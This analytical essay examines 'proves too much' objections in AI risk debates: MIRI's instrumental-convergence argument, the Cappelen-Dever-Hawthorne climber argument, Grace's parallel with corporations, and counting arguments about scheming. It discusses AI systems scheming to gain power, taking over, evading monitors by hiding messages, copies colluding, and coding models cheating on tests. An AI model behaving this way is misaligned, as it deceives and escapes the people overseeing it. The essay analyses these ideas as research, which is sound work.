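In the first row, they may still disagree about whether the technique is worth having. Yudkowsky thinks a safe but weak system would achieve little, because somebody else would soon build a stronger one. If he is right, the technique does what its supporter says and people die anyway. But his reason is a prediction about companies and governments, so the evidence for it has to come from how they behave.

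A pessimist can answer the charge that his theory can't be tested by using the reasoning behind it to make predictions about ordinary models. Suppose he thinks that monitors fail against superintelligence because hiding a message is easier than finding one. He can predict that hiding will already have the advantage when two ordinary models play the two roles, and that this advantage will grow as both improve. If the advantage shrinks instead, that doesn't refute his conditional claim, but it removes his reason for believing it.

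### Losing part of the condition

People can state a condition carefully and still drop part of it before they reach their conclusion. *MIRI's "The Problem" hinges on diagnostic dilution* calls this mistake diagnostic dilution and accuses the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, of making it. The essay starts with a joke version. You are about to meet someone and wonder how many children they have. The answer is a whole number that fits into 32 bits, and more than 99.9% of those numbers are over a million, so, the argument goes, this person almost certainly has more than a million children.

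The essay's example of Bob the vet is easier to put into numbers. Imagine a town where 1,000 people may prescribe medicines. Of these, 950 are doctors, who may all prescribe the diabetes drug Ozempic, and 50 are vets, who may not. If you know only that Bob may prescribe medicines, there is a 95% chance that he may prescribe Ozempic. But you know that he is a vet, so the chance is zero. "Bob may prescribe medicines" follows from "Bob is a vet", but anyone who reasons only from the weaker statement ignores the fact that rules out Ozempic.

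The mistake is easy to make because a very similar argument is valid. If all vets may prescribe medicines, and everyone who may prescribe medicines may prescribe Ozempic, then all vets may prescribe Ozempic. The argument is no longer valid if "everyone" is replaced with "nearly everyone", because the exceptions could include all the vets.

According to the essay, MIRI makes the following argument about useful AI systems. An AI system that builds football stadiums by itself has to deal with unreliable suppliers, negotiate planning permission and decide where to spend money, so it shows a lot of goal-directed behaviour. Systems that pursue goals often try to eliminate anyone who threatens them, because nearly any goal is easier to achieve if nobody can stop you, an idea usually called instrumental convergence. The stadium builder is therefore likely to try to eliminate people who threaten it.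 The essay objects that if you imagine the stadium builder at work, nothing about the job requires eliminating anybody. It says the danger appears only when you ignore the stadiums and think about goal-directed systems in general.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 1,000 possible goal-directed systems:

| | Would eliminate threats | Would not | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stadium builders | 2 | 18 | 20 |
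| Other systems | 898 | 82 | 980 |
| All goal-directed systems | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

If goal-directed systems in general had a 90% chance of being dangerous, but those that build stadiums had only a 10% chance, someone who judged a stadium builder only by the fact that it is goal-directed would overestimate the danger ninefold. The real figure for stadium builders might be as high as for other goal-directed systems, in which case ignoring the stadiums would not distort the estimate.

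One reader objected that the real fault in the example about children is the assumption that all 32-bit numbers are equally likely. Another pointed out that most 32-bit numbers in real computers are small, so a better starting assumption would give a guess much lower than a million, though still a bad guess about children.

A more interesting reply came from a reader who worked out how unusual the stadium builders would have to be. In the table, only 100 of the 1,000 systems are harmless. If 90% of stadium builders are harmless, there can't be more than 111 of them, because 90% of any larger number would exceed 100. In general, the share of goal-directed systems that build stadiums can't be more than:

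share of goal-directed systems that are harmless / share of stadium builders that are harmless

So the essay's objection works only if useful systems are a rare kind of goal-directed system. The reader doubted this, since systems that carry out long, complicated tasks are the standard example of goal-directed ones. The author replied that any particular task is rare among all imaginable goals, and that people talking about instrumental convergence have those imaginable goals in mind.

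The author's answer seems right, because companies don't pick AI systems at random from all conceivable ones. But it only shows that stadium builders could be much safer than goal-directed systems in general. To argue that they are safer, the author imagines one, which is also weak evidence.

Other readers thought the example was too easy. An AI system that builds one stadium can stop when it is finished, whereas one that tries to earn as much as possible from a stadium always has a reason to acquire more power. Developers might also fail to instil the intended goal. A system that wants to build stadiums, legally or not, might threaten the mayor to get a permit. The author replied that the essay assumes only that the system builds stadiums and leaves open what the system wants. On this view, the difficulty of instilling the right goal matters only once MIRI has shown that a slightly wrong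 one leads to disaster.

The author also describes two ways to repair the argument. One is to consider AI systems that have to work while under attack, as in a war, where removing threats is part of the job. The other is to add the premise that smart systems with some goal-directed habits tend to acquire the rest. The author thinks the evidence for this premise is weak. Coding models sometimes cheat on tests, as if passing were a strong goal, but the author had never seen one try to persuade a user to give it an easier assignment. This is one user's experience with the models of the time, and developers could test the premise more carefully.

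The essay may be unfair to MIRI, since its author calls the stadium argument a caricature and a reader complained that it doesn't quote the reasoning it attacks. But the mistake is common, and optimists make it too. For example, someone might reason that because an AI agent is a language model, and nearly all conversations with language models are harmless, it is fine to give this agent the passwords to a bank's servers.

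### A climb to Armageddon

Suppose a rock climber is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks you for chalk to improve her grip. You should refuse, because the chalk would help her climb higher without preventing the fall, and it is better for her to break a few bones now than to die later.

In *AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* (2024), published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne use this climber to argue against making AI systems safer. They assume that AI threatens humanity's existence, and conclude that safety measures may make the threat worse. They offer the argument partly as a puzzle, since anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant has to decide which premise to give up.

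The table sets out their premises for the climber and for AI, and adds a parallel argument about aviation.

| | Climber | AI | Aviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certain failure | She will fall. | AI will cause a disaster. | An airliner will crash. |
| Getting worse | The higher you expect her to be when she first falls, the worse you expect things to go. | The more powerful you expect AI to be at its first disaster, the worse you expect things to go. | The bigger you expect the next airliner that crashes to be, the worse you expect things to go. |
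| Comparison | Chalk raises the height you should expect. | Safety measures raise the power you should expect. | Maintenance checklists raise the size you should expect, because manufacturers build bigger airliners while everyone waits for the next crash. |
| Common decency | Don't do what you expect to make things worse. | The same. | The same. |
| Conclusion | Don't give her chalk. | Don't adopt safety measures. | Don't use checklists. |

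Cappelen and colleagues define a disaster as an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people. They don't claim to know how bad any particular disaster would be. A high fall from a cliff onto pillows may do less damage than a low fall onto spikes. Their argument requires only that higher falls are worse on average.

The conclusion about checklists is plainly false. Cappelen and colleagues say their argument doesn't apply to checklists, because the "getting worse" and "comparison" premises don't easily carry over. They write that checklists don't obviously make future airliners more dangerous. In a footnote, they acknowledge that checklists may have led to bigger airliners and so to deadlier crashes, but say the benefits of air travel clearly outweigh this.

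If that is what happened, the "comparison" premise is true of aviation, and the fault must be in the "getting worse" premise. Suppose that one crash a year kills 50 people without checklists, while with checklists there is a single crash in ten years, which kills 300. The first crash is six times as deadly with checklists, but over the ten years 300 people die instead of 500. The premise is false of aviation because it is based only on the first crash, and the benefits of flying are another reason to want the checklists.

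The premise works for the climber because her first fall ends the climb. AI would be like the climber if a small early disaster persuaded people to stop and a large late one killed everybody. But suppose an early disaster kills 10,000 people and companies carry on. They would still reach the dangerous levels of capability, and those who refused safety measures would have prevented nothing. Whether people would stop depends on politics, which neither the climber example nor the premises cover.

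Cappelen and colleagues discuss a version of this objection, which they call holism. In their example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. If you do, the first attack will kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but obviously you should save it, because 2,000 fewer people will die overall. They say holists challenge the "comparison" premise. That seems to be a slip, since they also say holists agree that safety measures make the first failure worse. The example refutes the "getting worse" premise instead.

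They reply that the AI case is less certain than the terrorist's plan. The destruction of the village might lead the town to protect itself. Safety measures might also bring the final disaster sooner, because AI that seems safe attracts more money and so progresses faster. Both are possible, but the argument then depends on uncertain forecasts.

They repeat the argument in answer to another kind of holist, who hopes that people will learn from failures. If chalk makes one climb worse, they say, it makes each later climb worse too. As with the airliners, this overlooks the number of falls, since a climber with good chalk may fall once where another falls ten times.

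Their other candidate responses are optimism and mitigation. An optimist rejects the premise that failure is certain, because safety might improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues see three obstacles:

- Every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, which limits how reliable it can be. They call this bottlenecking.
- Near-perfect safety takes very precise control, like hitting an ever smaller bullseye, whereas almost any use of great power can do damage. They call this the perfection barrier.
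- If an AI system's power to protect and its power to harm grow together, harm will sometimes get ahead by chance, and one such moment may be enough. They call this equilibrium fluctuation, and compare it to Superman and Lex Luthor both growing stronger.

These are good reasons to doubt that safeguards will ever be perfect, but an optimist doesn't need them to be. Suppose that safety measures cut the chance of a disaster from 90% to 50% but make any disaster that still happens one and a half times as bad. If a disaster without the measures counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm falls from 0.9 to 0.75. The argument works only if failure is certain or nearly certain even with safety measures, and the imperfection of safeguards doesn't establish that.

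Someone who favours mitigation accepts that AI will fail but wants to reduce the harm, as a safety net does for a falling climber. Cappelen and colleagues think the same three obstacles apply, and that undoing harm is even harder than preventing it. They also worry that mitigation might delay failures until AI is more powerful. But they concede that climbing with handles fixed to the cliff could be a great idea, since the handles help the climber get higher and she can also grab them to slow her fall. Many proposed safety measures may be more like handles than chalk. A monitor that blocks harmful messages, for example, might also cut a system off once it starts to misbehave.

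The argument also leaves out one kind of safety measure. A reader on a forum page with the abstract by Cappelen and colleagues objected that the main measure people like Yudkowsky ask for is to stop building more powerful AI. That is like asking the climber to come down, which doesn't raise the height of her fall. So the "comparison" premise is false of a pause. This may not trouble Cappelen and colleagues, who mention a ban on some AI research as a possible consequence of their argument.

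A conditional claim survives the objection. If AI is nearly certain to cause a disaster whatever we do, the first disaster will decide everything that follows, and a safety measure only delays it, then the measure does harm. Checklists are not a counterexample, because the first crash doesn't decide everything that follows. Cappelen and colleagues say their argument would apply more forcefully to transport if we were heading for vehicles that carried millions of people. They think AI is heading toward something similar. But to use the conditional claim against a particular technique, they would need evidence that all three conditions hold for it.

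### Does an AI researcher have to be aligned already?

People also use a dilemma to argue that the plan to have AI systems do alignment research is useless. If the system is aligned, people have already solved alignment and don't need its research, and if it isn't, they can't trust its research.

People all the time hire tax lawyers, surgeons and other experts who know more than they do, and they are often right to. Nobody should do so if we accept the argument that a client who knows enough to be sure a tax lawyer is right doesn't need her, and that any other client can't trust her. The same reasoning would rule out hiring any expert whose work the client can't fully check.

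Even if you couldn't do a lawyer's job, you can rely on her licence, her record with other clients, a second opinion and the fact that she has a career to lose. This example reveals one hidden premise in the argument, that you can have good grounds for trusting someone only if you could do the job yourself.

The dilemma about AI has another hidden premise, that aligning the AI that does the research is the same problem as the one it will work on. The same reasoning would imply that a city able to find one honest detective to investigate its police force has already solved its corruption problem, when finding that detective is much easier than making the whole force honest. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* describes a plan for AI systems that do alignment research about as well as top human experts, and says they needn't be superintelligent. People would have to align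 those systems well enough to get honest work out of them, and the systems would then work on how to align much more capable ones.

So the dilemma proves too much. Some critics of the plan would partly accept the consequence, though, because they think hiring experts often goes badly. One such critic, johnswentworth, describes what can go wrong when the client is ignorant in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). The expert may deliver something that looks right and hide its faults, which can be lucrative. The client and expert may wrongly think they understand each other. Or a well-meaning expert may give up on the client's incoherent instructions, do what seems best and misjudge what the client wants.

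This is a better argument than the dilemma. It doesn't rule out hiring experts, and it gives clients a reason to learn more about the subject first. It also applies to AI systems that mean well, since the misunderstandings don't require bad intentions. johnswentworth expects the client's ignorance to be the main obstacle in practice, a claim about how often hiring goes wrong that people can investigate.

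The usual ways of coping with experts are also likely to work less well for AI systems. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) warns that AI systems may produce solutions whose supporting arguments humans can't evaluate. It also expects their outputs to be more alike than those of different humans, because the systems share weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts), data and training methods. A second opinion from a copy of the same model is therefore worth much less than one from another lawyer. An AI system also has no licence or career to lose in the way a lawyer does.

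*Can we safely automate alignment research* presents it as somewhat reassuring that other fields have similar problems. If companies can't check the work of AI systems, many profitable uses of AI will be delayed, so companies will put a lot of effort into finding better ways to check it. But according to the essay, mistakes in those fields may matter less than mistakes in alignment research, and the solutions may come too late.

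The dilemma is a bad argument with or without these differences. But they do support a narrower warning, that people shouldn't rely on research they can't check when the only second opinion comes from a copy of the system that produced it. Unlike the dilemma, this warning is something developers can act on, by getting the second opinion from a differently trained model. To find out how often the two models make the same mistake, developers can test both on research in which people have planted errors.

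## When the parallel is disputed or the consequence is accepted

People who face a proves-too-much objection often answer that the two cases differ, or that the supposedly absurd conclusion is true. In the last of the sixteen counterarguments in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) argued that the usual argument for existential risk from AI would also show that corporations are going to ruin the future. (An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or another disaster from which humanity could never recover.) People have given both answers to this objection. Grace still considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but she doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

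### Grace's argument about corporations

Grace sets out the argument about AI in three steps. By "superhuman" she means somewhat more capable than the most capable human.

1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given system is likely to be goal-directed, meaning roughly that it acts to bring about particular outcomes.
2. If so, the outcomes these systems want will probably be about as bad for us as an empty universe.
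3. If most of them have such bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because they will be able to take control of it from humans.

She then replaces AI systems with corporations and leaves most of the wording alone. She admits that "a couple of pieces don't carry over", but doesn't think they are essential. The table lists her reasons for each step.

| Step | Reason in the argument about AI | Is it equally true of corporations? |
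| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Goal-directed systems are useful, so people will build them. | Yes. Investors want companies that pursue profit. |
| 1 | Training may produce goal-directed systems by accident. | No. Nobody trains a corporation, although competition does eliminate companies that don't make money. |
| 1 | Systems with inconsistent preferences have a reason to make them consistent. | Partly. Managers try to stop departments from working against each other, with mixed success. |
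| 2 | Most goals that differ from ours conflict badly with ours. | Yes, if this is as general as it sounds. Profit is not the same as human welfare. |
| 2 | A disastrous goal can be useful for a while. | Yes. Grace's example in the AI version is a system that only wants to maximize a company's revenue. |
| 2 | Nobody knows how to give an AI system the goal they intend. | Partly. Owners use contracts and bonuses, which work imperfectly. |
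| 3 | AI could destroy humanity quickly, perhaps after rapidly improving itself. | No. Corporations improve, but not at that speed. |
| 3 | AI could gradually gain power because it is more intelligent than humans. | Yes, compared with an individual. No, compared with humanity as a whole. |

Somebody might doubt that a corporation has goals or intelligence. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, an earlier essay that compares organisations with AI, answers that economists routinely model organisations as having preferences. The essay also reports that Luke Muehlhauser, who has written about AI risk, did not count organisations as potential superintelligences because he considered them less versatile than humans. That is doubtful for a large company, which can hire both poets and plumbers.

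The unwanted consequence is that corporations will very probably bring about a future as bad as an empty universe. Grace agrees that corporations cause real problems, but says people don't generally consider those problems existentially deadly.

Grace's parallel with corporations is most useful against the claim that most goals unlike ours are disastrous. Some people support that claim with Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that human value is fragile. If a set of values left out just one thing that people care about, such as not being bored, the best future according to those values might be a single perfect moment repeated forever. A company that pursues only revenue leaves out nearly everything people care about, but Grace points out that many people broadly favor having corporations.

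A pessimist can answer that customers, competitors and the law limit what companies can do, so companies never get to rebuild the world to suit their goals. That is a good answer, but it means a bad goal is disastrous only when its owner has enormous power. The argument then depends mainly on the third step, where the parallel is weakest.

### The reply that corporations are too weak

Grace expected people to say that corporations are less dangerous because they consist of humans who can restrain them, or because they aren't smart or coherent enough. She replied that the argument about AI then has to include these differences, so that it applies to AI and not to corporations.

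One reader thought this was unfair because Grace had written the outline of the argument herself, so she was to blame if it left out differences that people had already discussed at length. She based the outline on many conversations and some reading, and it may well be weaker than the best version of the argument. Her demand is still reasonable. If corporations are safe because they are easier to restrain, a pessimist should be able to add the claim that AI will be harder to restrain, and then defend it.

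In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) give a version of the argument that concerns AI systems able to overpower all of humanity, not systems somewhat more capable than one human. They argue that people will keep building more capable systems until some reach that level, because people want things that are very hard to achieve, such as the prevention of all diseases, and because competition makes goals harder. For example, if one party uses a powerful AI system to place its election advertisements, the other party needs a system that can win against it.

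Those who dispute the parallel say corporations have no clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity. A corporation contains relatively few people, who only partly share its aims and lose a lot of effort to poor coordination.

This reply works because the new premise is false of corporations. It also makes the argument harder to defend. The pessimist can no longer rely on a system that is only a little smarter than any human, and has to explain how AI will become stronger than eight billion people who have tools, armies and AI systems of their own.

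Others have tried to say more exactly what corporations can't do. According to Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, corporations are superhuman only at mental work that people can split up and do in parallel. On other tasks they do no better than a very capable human. *Are corporations superintelligent* says that a corporation can design every part of a smartphone, which no individual can, but that no number of employees could write an operating system in one minute or play great chess at one second per move. *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, a video transcript about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most kinds of mental work), grants that SpaceX designs better rockets than any single engineer could. It adds that a calculator is superhuman at arithmetic, and that this doesn't make it a general superintelligence.

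An AI system's speed matters if the danger is that it will act before people can respond. If it can do a year's planning in a day, a government that takes a month to approve a response will be too late. Speed matters less if the danger is that AI will gradually acquire most of the world's wealth, since people would have decades to notice.

Several of Grace's readers thought copying was the important difference. A company that wants a thousand more engineers has to find them, pay them and get them to work together, whereas the owner of an AI engineer can run a thousand copies on a thousand sets of chips. The readers expected the copies to cooperate better than employees do because they would all have the same goals. That doesn't quite follow, because the copies would have to want the same state of the world, rather than each wanting the same thing for itself. If my copy and I each wanted to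 live alone in my house, for example, we would quarrel.

Readers also pointed out that a corporation depends on its staff, who can refuse to do something terrible, and that a big conspiracy among them would probably leak. This difference is important, but AI systems aren't fully independent of human workers yet. As long as people run the power stations and chip factories, an AI system that got rid of them would lose its supply of electricity and new chips.

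In a short reply on Twitter, Nate Soares denied that humans can "stack into superintelligent corps", but said that if they could, people should give those corporations good values. So he rejects the parallel between AI and existing corporations, but accepts the consequence for imaginary corporations that are much more capable. This counts in his favor, because he applies the same rule to corporations and AI instead of making an exception for AI.

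### Could one soldier take over the world?

A commenter under Jenner and Treutlein's post soon raised the same kind of objection to the new premise. The commenter agreed that some sufficiently capable AI system could take over the world of 2022, but argued that the world will change as AI improves. People will get better at controlling AI systems and may have other AI systems to help them.

The commenter drew a parallel with soldiers. For much of history, a soldier with a sword and shield was only slightly more capable than a civilian, and a small group of civilians working together could beat him. Soldiers have since acquired guns, cannons and missiles. The commenter wrote that, by Jenner and Treutlein's reasoning, a single soldier will eventually be powerful enough to take over the world.

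The commenter noted that this isn't completely fanciful, since the Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire began with 168 soldiers, and a modern army would need far fewer. But no single soldier today could take over even a small city. The nearest thing is a military coup, and the plotters have to win over a large part of the army. Many coups fail because people planning to break their promises to the government find it hard to trust each other. The commenter concluded that a lot depends on whether AI systems would conspire with one another, and asked why they wouldn't just work for humans, who own most of the property.

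One of the two authors admitted that their post hadn't dealt with this well, and did not take up the soldier. The author thought AI systems probably would conspire at some point, but gave two other reasons to worry:

- AI might improve so suddenly that it has no reason to go on working within human society. If there is a 30% chance of this, for example, the hope that AI systems will stay within human society has at most a 70% chance of coming true.
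- AI systems might obey the law and never visibly take over, while people who own the whole economy on paper find it harder and harder to get what they want.

The commenter doubted that AI would improve that suddenly, and didn't think the slower outcome was obviously worse than life today. They argued that corporations and governments already trick people sometimes, but most of us are still much better off than we would have been in the Stone Age. The author replied that this could change, since better marketing might help people up to a point and then become persuasive enough to do them irreparable harm.

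The soldier is a good parallel for the premise that anything whose abilities keep growing will eventually be able to take over the world. Soldiers' abilities did keep growing, and a modern soldier could probably defeat a medieval village. The premise still fails, because the abilities of everyone who might stop a soldier grew as well.

So the pessimist should claim that AI will improve faster than people's defences against it. If AI systems become twice as powerful each year and the defences only one and a half times as strong, then after ten years the systems will have gained on the defences by a factor of about 18. If both double every year, the systems won't gain at all. The author who replied expected AI to improve much faster than people's ability to deal with it. The author thought that whether AI systems can help keep each other in check was a crux, and that it depended on how well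 techniques such as debate would work.

The conquest of the Incas is better evidence for the pessimist than the commenter suggested. *Precedents for the unprecedented* treats it as a warning, because a small force with better coordination seized control of a civilisation, partly by exploiting a civil war. Pizarro's men had weapons that the Incas lacked, so the defences had not kept up. The conquest shows how dangerous a big lead can be, but it doesn't show that AI will get one.

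### Readers who accept the consequence

Some readers accepted Grace's parallel but thought she was wrong about corporations. One predicted that people who are terrified of AI might say corporations scare them almost as much. Another mentioned a book by Joel Bakan that compares corporations to psychopaths.

To accept the consequence, though, you have to believe that corporations will very probably leave us with a future about as bad as an empty universe. Somebody who thinks companies poison rivers and corrupt politicians can still agree with Grace that her argument leads to a false conclusion.

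One reader accepted the consequence by pointing out that corporations are now leading the development of AI. The reader imagined a person who warned 500 years ago that corporations would be badly aligned with human interests and would end up destroying life on Earth, and thought this person had been proved right.

This won't persuade anyone who doubts that AI is dangerous, because the danger it attributes to corporations is just the danger from AI. But it also creates a problem for Grace, who can't use the safety of corporations against an argument that AI is dangerous if the only reason for thinking corporations safe is that AI is safe. She needs the corporate version of the argument to imply that corporations would destroy us even without building AI. It does imply this, since it relies on the corporations' own goals and power.

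Jenner and Treutlein accept a little of this. They think economic competition could lead to very bad results in the long run, but much more slowly than AI, if at all.

Another writer argued that Grace had picked the wrong organisations. The governments of the United States and China are much more powerful than any corporation, and we should expect the biggest risks to come from the most powerful organisations. Governments have built large stockpiles of nuclear weapons and apparently come close to using them several times. Some have seized a great deal of power and brought disaster on huge numbers of people. Corporations may look safe partly because governments don't let them have nuclear weapons.

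The writer imagined contacting a second Earth where nobody had ever formed a group larger than a family. If its people asked whether bigger organisations were dangerous, telling them only about corporations would be a mistake.

This seems right, and it makes the consequence harder to dismiss. But no government has ever ruled everyone, and none has lasted forever. The writer thought it plausible, though not probable, that new technology would change this, and wasn't sure whether the record of governments supported or undermined the argument about AI.

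Governments count against the version of the argument that Grace criticised, since they have been far more powerful than individuals for thousands of years without ending human history. Jenner and Treutlein's version is unaffected, because no government has been more powerful than everyone else put together. Governments have also killed far more people than corporations have, which fits the idea that danger increases with power.

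### How probabilities limit the choice

Somebody who finds the premises of an argument convincing and its conclusion absurd has to change his mind about something. Probabilities make it possible to say by how much. Call the conclusion Q. If the premises together entail Q, then

P(all the premises are true) ≤ P(Q)

because Q is true in every situation in which the premises are all true.

Here is a simple version of the argument about corporations, with Q as the claim that corporations will ruin the future:

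- A: Corporations pursue goals.
- B: Those goals differ from what is good for people.
- C: Corporations are more powerful than individual people.
- D: Anything that pursues such goals and is more powerful than individual people will ruin the future.

If you give each of the four premises a probability of 0.9 and treat them as independent, the probability that they are all true is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Q must be true whenever all the premises are, so its probability must be at least about 0.66, and you can't consistently give it a probability of 0.05.

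You could fix this in several ways:

| Change | What you have to believe |
| --- | --- |
| Accept the consequence | Q has a probability of at least 0.66. |
| Doubt all the premises equally | Each has a probability of at most 0.47. |
| Doubt only D | D has a probability of at most 0.07. |

Denying that the premises are independent doesn't help much. If each of the four premises is false in 10 futures out of 100, at most 40 futures contain a false premise. All four are true in at least 60, so Q must still have a probability of at least 0.60.

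Saying that the premises don't entail Q would help, and it is a fair point, because Grace's outline is full of words like "likely" and "probably". But if the premises, when true, make Q 80% likely, then Q must still have a probability of at least 0.8 × 0.66, or about 0.52.

Deciding which change to make requires comparing the evidence for the premises with the evidence against the conclusion, because the arithmetic doesn't settle it. In this example, A, B and C are hard to doubt, because anyone can observe that companies pursue profit, that this sometimes hurts people, and that a big company can do more than a person can. The choice is therefore between giving up D and accepting Q.

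D is a sweeping claim, and we could test it mainly on corporations and governments. The history of corporations is evidence against Q, though somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be here to discuss it if corporations had already destroyed humanity. But people would have survived smaller takeovers and could describe them. The most famous is probably the East India Company's. The company had its own army and ruled much of India until the British government took over in 1858. That is frightening, but it is also an example of something stronger stopping a corporation. So it seems much more reasonable to give up D than to believe that corporations will probably ruin the future.

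Sometimes it is better to accept the consequence. The astronomer Tycho Brahe objected that if the Earth moved around the sun, the stars would appear to shift slightly over the year unless they were absurdly far away, and nobody could see any shift. He found such distances absurd partly because stars that far away would have to be vastly bigger than the sun to look as large as they did. But the stars are that far away, and they look larger than they should only because their light blurs. Astronomers measured the shift in the 1830s. Somebody who wants to accept Grace's consequence needs similar evidence about corporations, perhaps that they are escaping the control of governments.

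Giving up D doesn't make AI safe. A pessimist can replace C and D with narrower premises:

- C*: AI systems will be more powerful than everyone else put together.
- D*: Anything that pursues such goals and is more powerful than everyone else put together will ruin the future.

Corporations are no evidence against D*. But C* is much less certain than C was. If its probability is 0.5 and each of the other three premises still has a probability of 0.9, the probability that all four are true is about 0.36. The argument still gives a good reason to worry about AI, but not to be nearly sure of disaster.

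### Which differences are relevant

Any two cases differ in some way, so someone can always reply to a parallel by naming a difference. For example, AI systems run on silicon chips, and corporations have annual general meetings. Most people can see that these differences are irrelevant, but it is harder to say why, and people in a heated argument often disagree about less obvious cases.

A relevant difference has to help explain why the conclusion is true in one case and false in the other. Dependence on staff is a relevant difference because staff can refuse to carry out orders, which makes a bad goal less dangerous. Nobody can explain how silicon makes a bad goal more dangerous, so being made of silicon is not a relevant difference.

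The pessimist must also be able to write the difference into the argument as a general condition, as Grace asked. "It can act without the help of people who might refuse" qualifies because it could apply to anything, while "It is an AI system" just names the case that the pessimist wants to keep.

Because the condition is general, people can test it on other cases. If dependence on people keeps organisations in check, coups should often fail when the plotters can't recruit enough soldiers, and they do. A dictator who replaces his soldiers with obedient machines should be more dangerous than one who doesn't. A difference invented only to save an argument usually leads to no such predictions, or to false ones. For example, a pessimist might say that corporations are harmless because the law created them, but the law also created governments' nuclear weapons programmes, which aren't harmless.

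Lastly, the parallel fails only if the AI system lacks whatever makes corporations safe. People often assume this without checking once they have explained why corporations are safe. Poor coordination seems to hold corporations back, but it might hold back copies of an AI system too. Developers can test this by giving several copies a task in which each can improve its own score by letting the others down. If the copies betray each other about as often as employees do, coordination doesn't distinguish AI systems from corporations, and the pessimist needs to find another difference.

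## Arguments that claim only a probability: counting possible AI goals

Many arguments about AI claim only that something is likely. One false conclusion can't refute such an argument, because a method that is right 80% of the time is still wrong one time in five. But a false conclusion can lower our trust in the method, and we can use probabilities to work out by how much. The best-known dispute of this sort is about whether advanced AI systems will scheme.

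In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) counts a system as scheming only if it does well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems. He estimates a 25% chance of scheming if developers use ordinary training methods to produce a system that is somewhat more capable than humans, pursues goals coherently and understands how they are training it. One of his main reasons for worrying is that so many different goals could lead a system to scheme.

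### The strict and hazy counting arguments

Suppose developers reward a system for collecting gold coins in a game, and it learns to collect them reliably. It might want any of these things:

- gold coins
- something that nearly always comes with gold coins
- the reward itself
- something unrelated, such as a world full of postage stamps, which it plans to pursue once it has more power

Coins, close substitutes for coins, and reward are all fairly specific goals. But almost any long-term goal can motivate scheming if scheming is a good strategy, so a schemer might want stamps, statues or very large prime numbers. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers among the systems that do well in training. According to the argument, this means we should expect training to produce a schemer, other things equal.

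Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doesn't rely on it. The argument works only if training is about equally likely to produce each of the systems on the list, and he sees no good reason to believe that. If a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may still eat at a Mexican restaurant because he prefers the food. Similarly, almost no arrangement of car parts is a working car, but factories still produce working cars because they don't arrange the parts at random.

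Selection during training might quickly overcome even an enormous imbalance in the number of possible goals. Carlsmith uses a made-up figure of 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each step of training can rule out half of the remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to cancel that imbalance, and he guesses that a large training run may have more than a million steps.

Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument. On this argument, there seem to be many ways for a system to become a schemer and still do well in training, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless somebody can explain why training won't produce a schemer. The number of goals still matters somewhat here. A system might also do well in training because it wants the lab's staff to get raises, but Carlsmith wouldn't take that possibility seriously just because nobody had ruled it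 out. He admits that the hazy argument is "unprincipled and informal".

### The parallel with memorizing

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parallel argument about neural networks, the programs with many adjustable numbers behind most modern AI systems. A network that gets its training examples right but fails on new ones has overfitted, which roughly means it has memorized the examples.

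Trained networks usually do well on new examples, but the parallel argument implies that, other things equal, we should expect them to overfit. The reasoning is that a network has to compute something fairly specific to do well on new examples, whereas one that overfits can do almost anything on them, so there are more possible networks that overfit.

Belrose and Pope illustrate this with a network that learned to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million pairs of such numbers, and 19,999 possible sums. An answer list that gives each pair any one of those sums could be written in 19,999^100,000,000 ways, a number with about 430 million digits. The researchers trained the network on only 992 pairs. Networks trained on this task learn to add pairs they have never seen. If training instead picked at random among the lists that have the right answers for those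 992 pairs, the network would get about one in 20,000 of the remaining problems right.

The counting argument also predicts that larger networks will do worse on new examples, because they can represent more functions and most of those functions are useless. Wider networks usually do better.

Real networks can represent the useless functions, so these can't be dismissed as merely theoretical. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by deliberately spoiling some networks, rewarding them for getting the training examples right and a separate set of examples wrong. The spoiled networks were nearly perfect on the training data but right less than 53% of the time on new data, where guessing would have given 50%. Ordinary training produced a network that was right 98.5% of the time. The adjustable numbers in the spoiled networks were often quite close to those in the good one, so ordinary training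 had avoided many bad networks nearby.

Belrose and Pope argue that both counting arguments fail because they rely on the principle of indifference, the rule that you should give all outcomes the same probability if you have no reason to favor any of them. The rule works for dice, but only because people make dice so that each face is equally likely to come up. It also gives different answers depending on how you divide up the outcomes. If the only outcomes are "it happens" and "it doesn't", everything has a 50% chance. If you treat every angle at which a die could come to rest as equally likely, you should expect it to end up tilted, which almost never happens.

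"Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom" argues that the hazy version of the counting argument also proves too much, since there are "lots of ways" for a model to overfit as well. It puts the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

### Replies to the parallel

Carlsmith agreed that his hazy argument would have given substantial weight to overfitting, but thought this would have been reasonable before anyone had checked whether neural networks overfit. He gave the example of Bob, who lives in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If that is all you know, a Chinese restaurant is a good guess for where he will have dinner. Then you learn that Bob recently had a choice of 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and played golf. Counting the options would have led you to guess wrong about that choice,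 but it isn't clear that you should now change your guess about dinner much.

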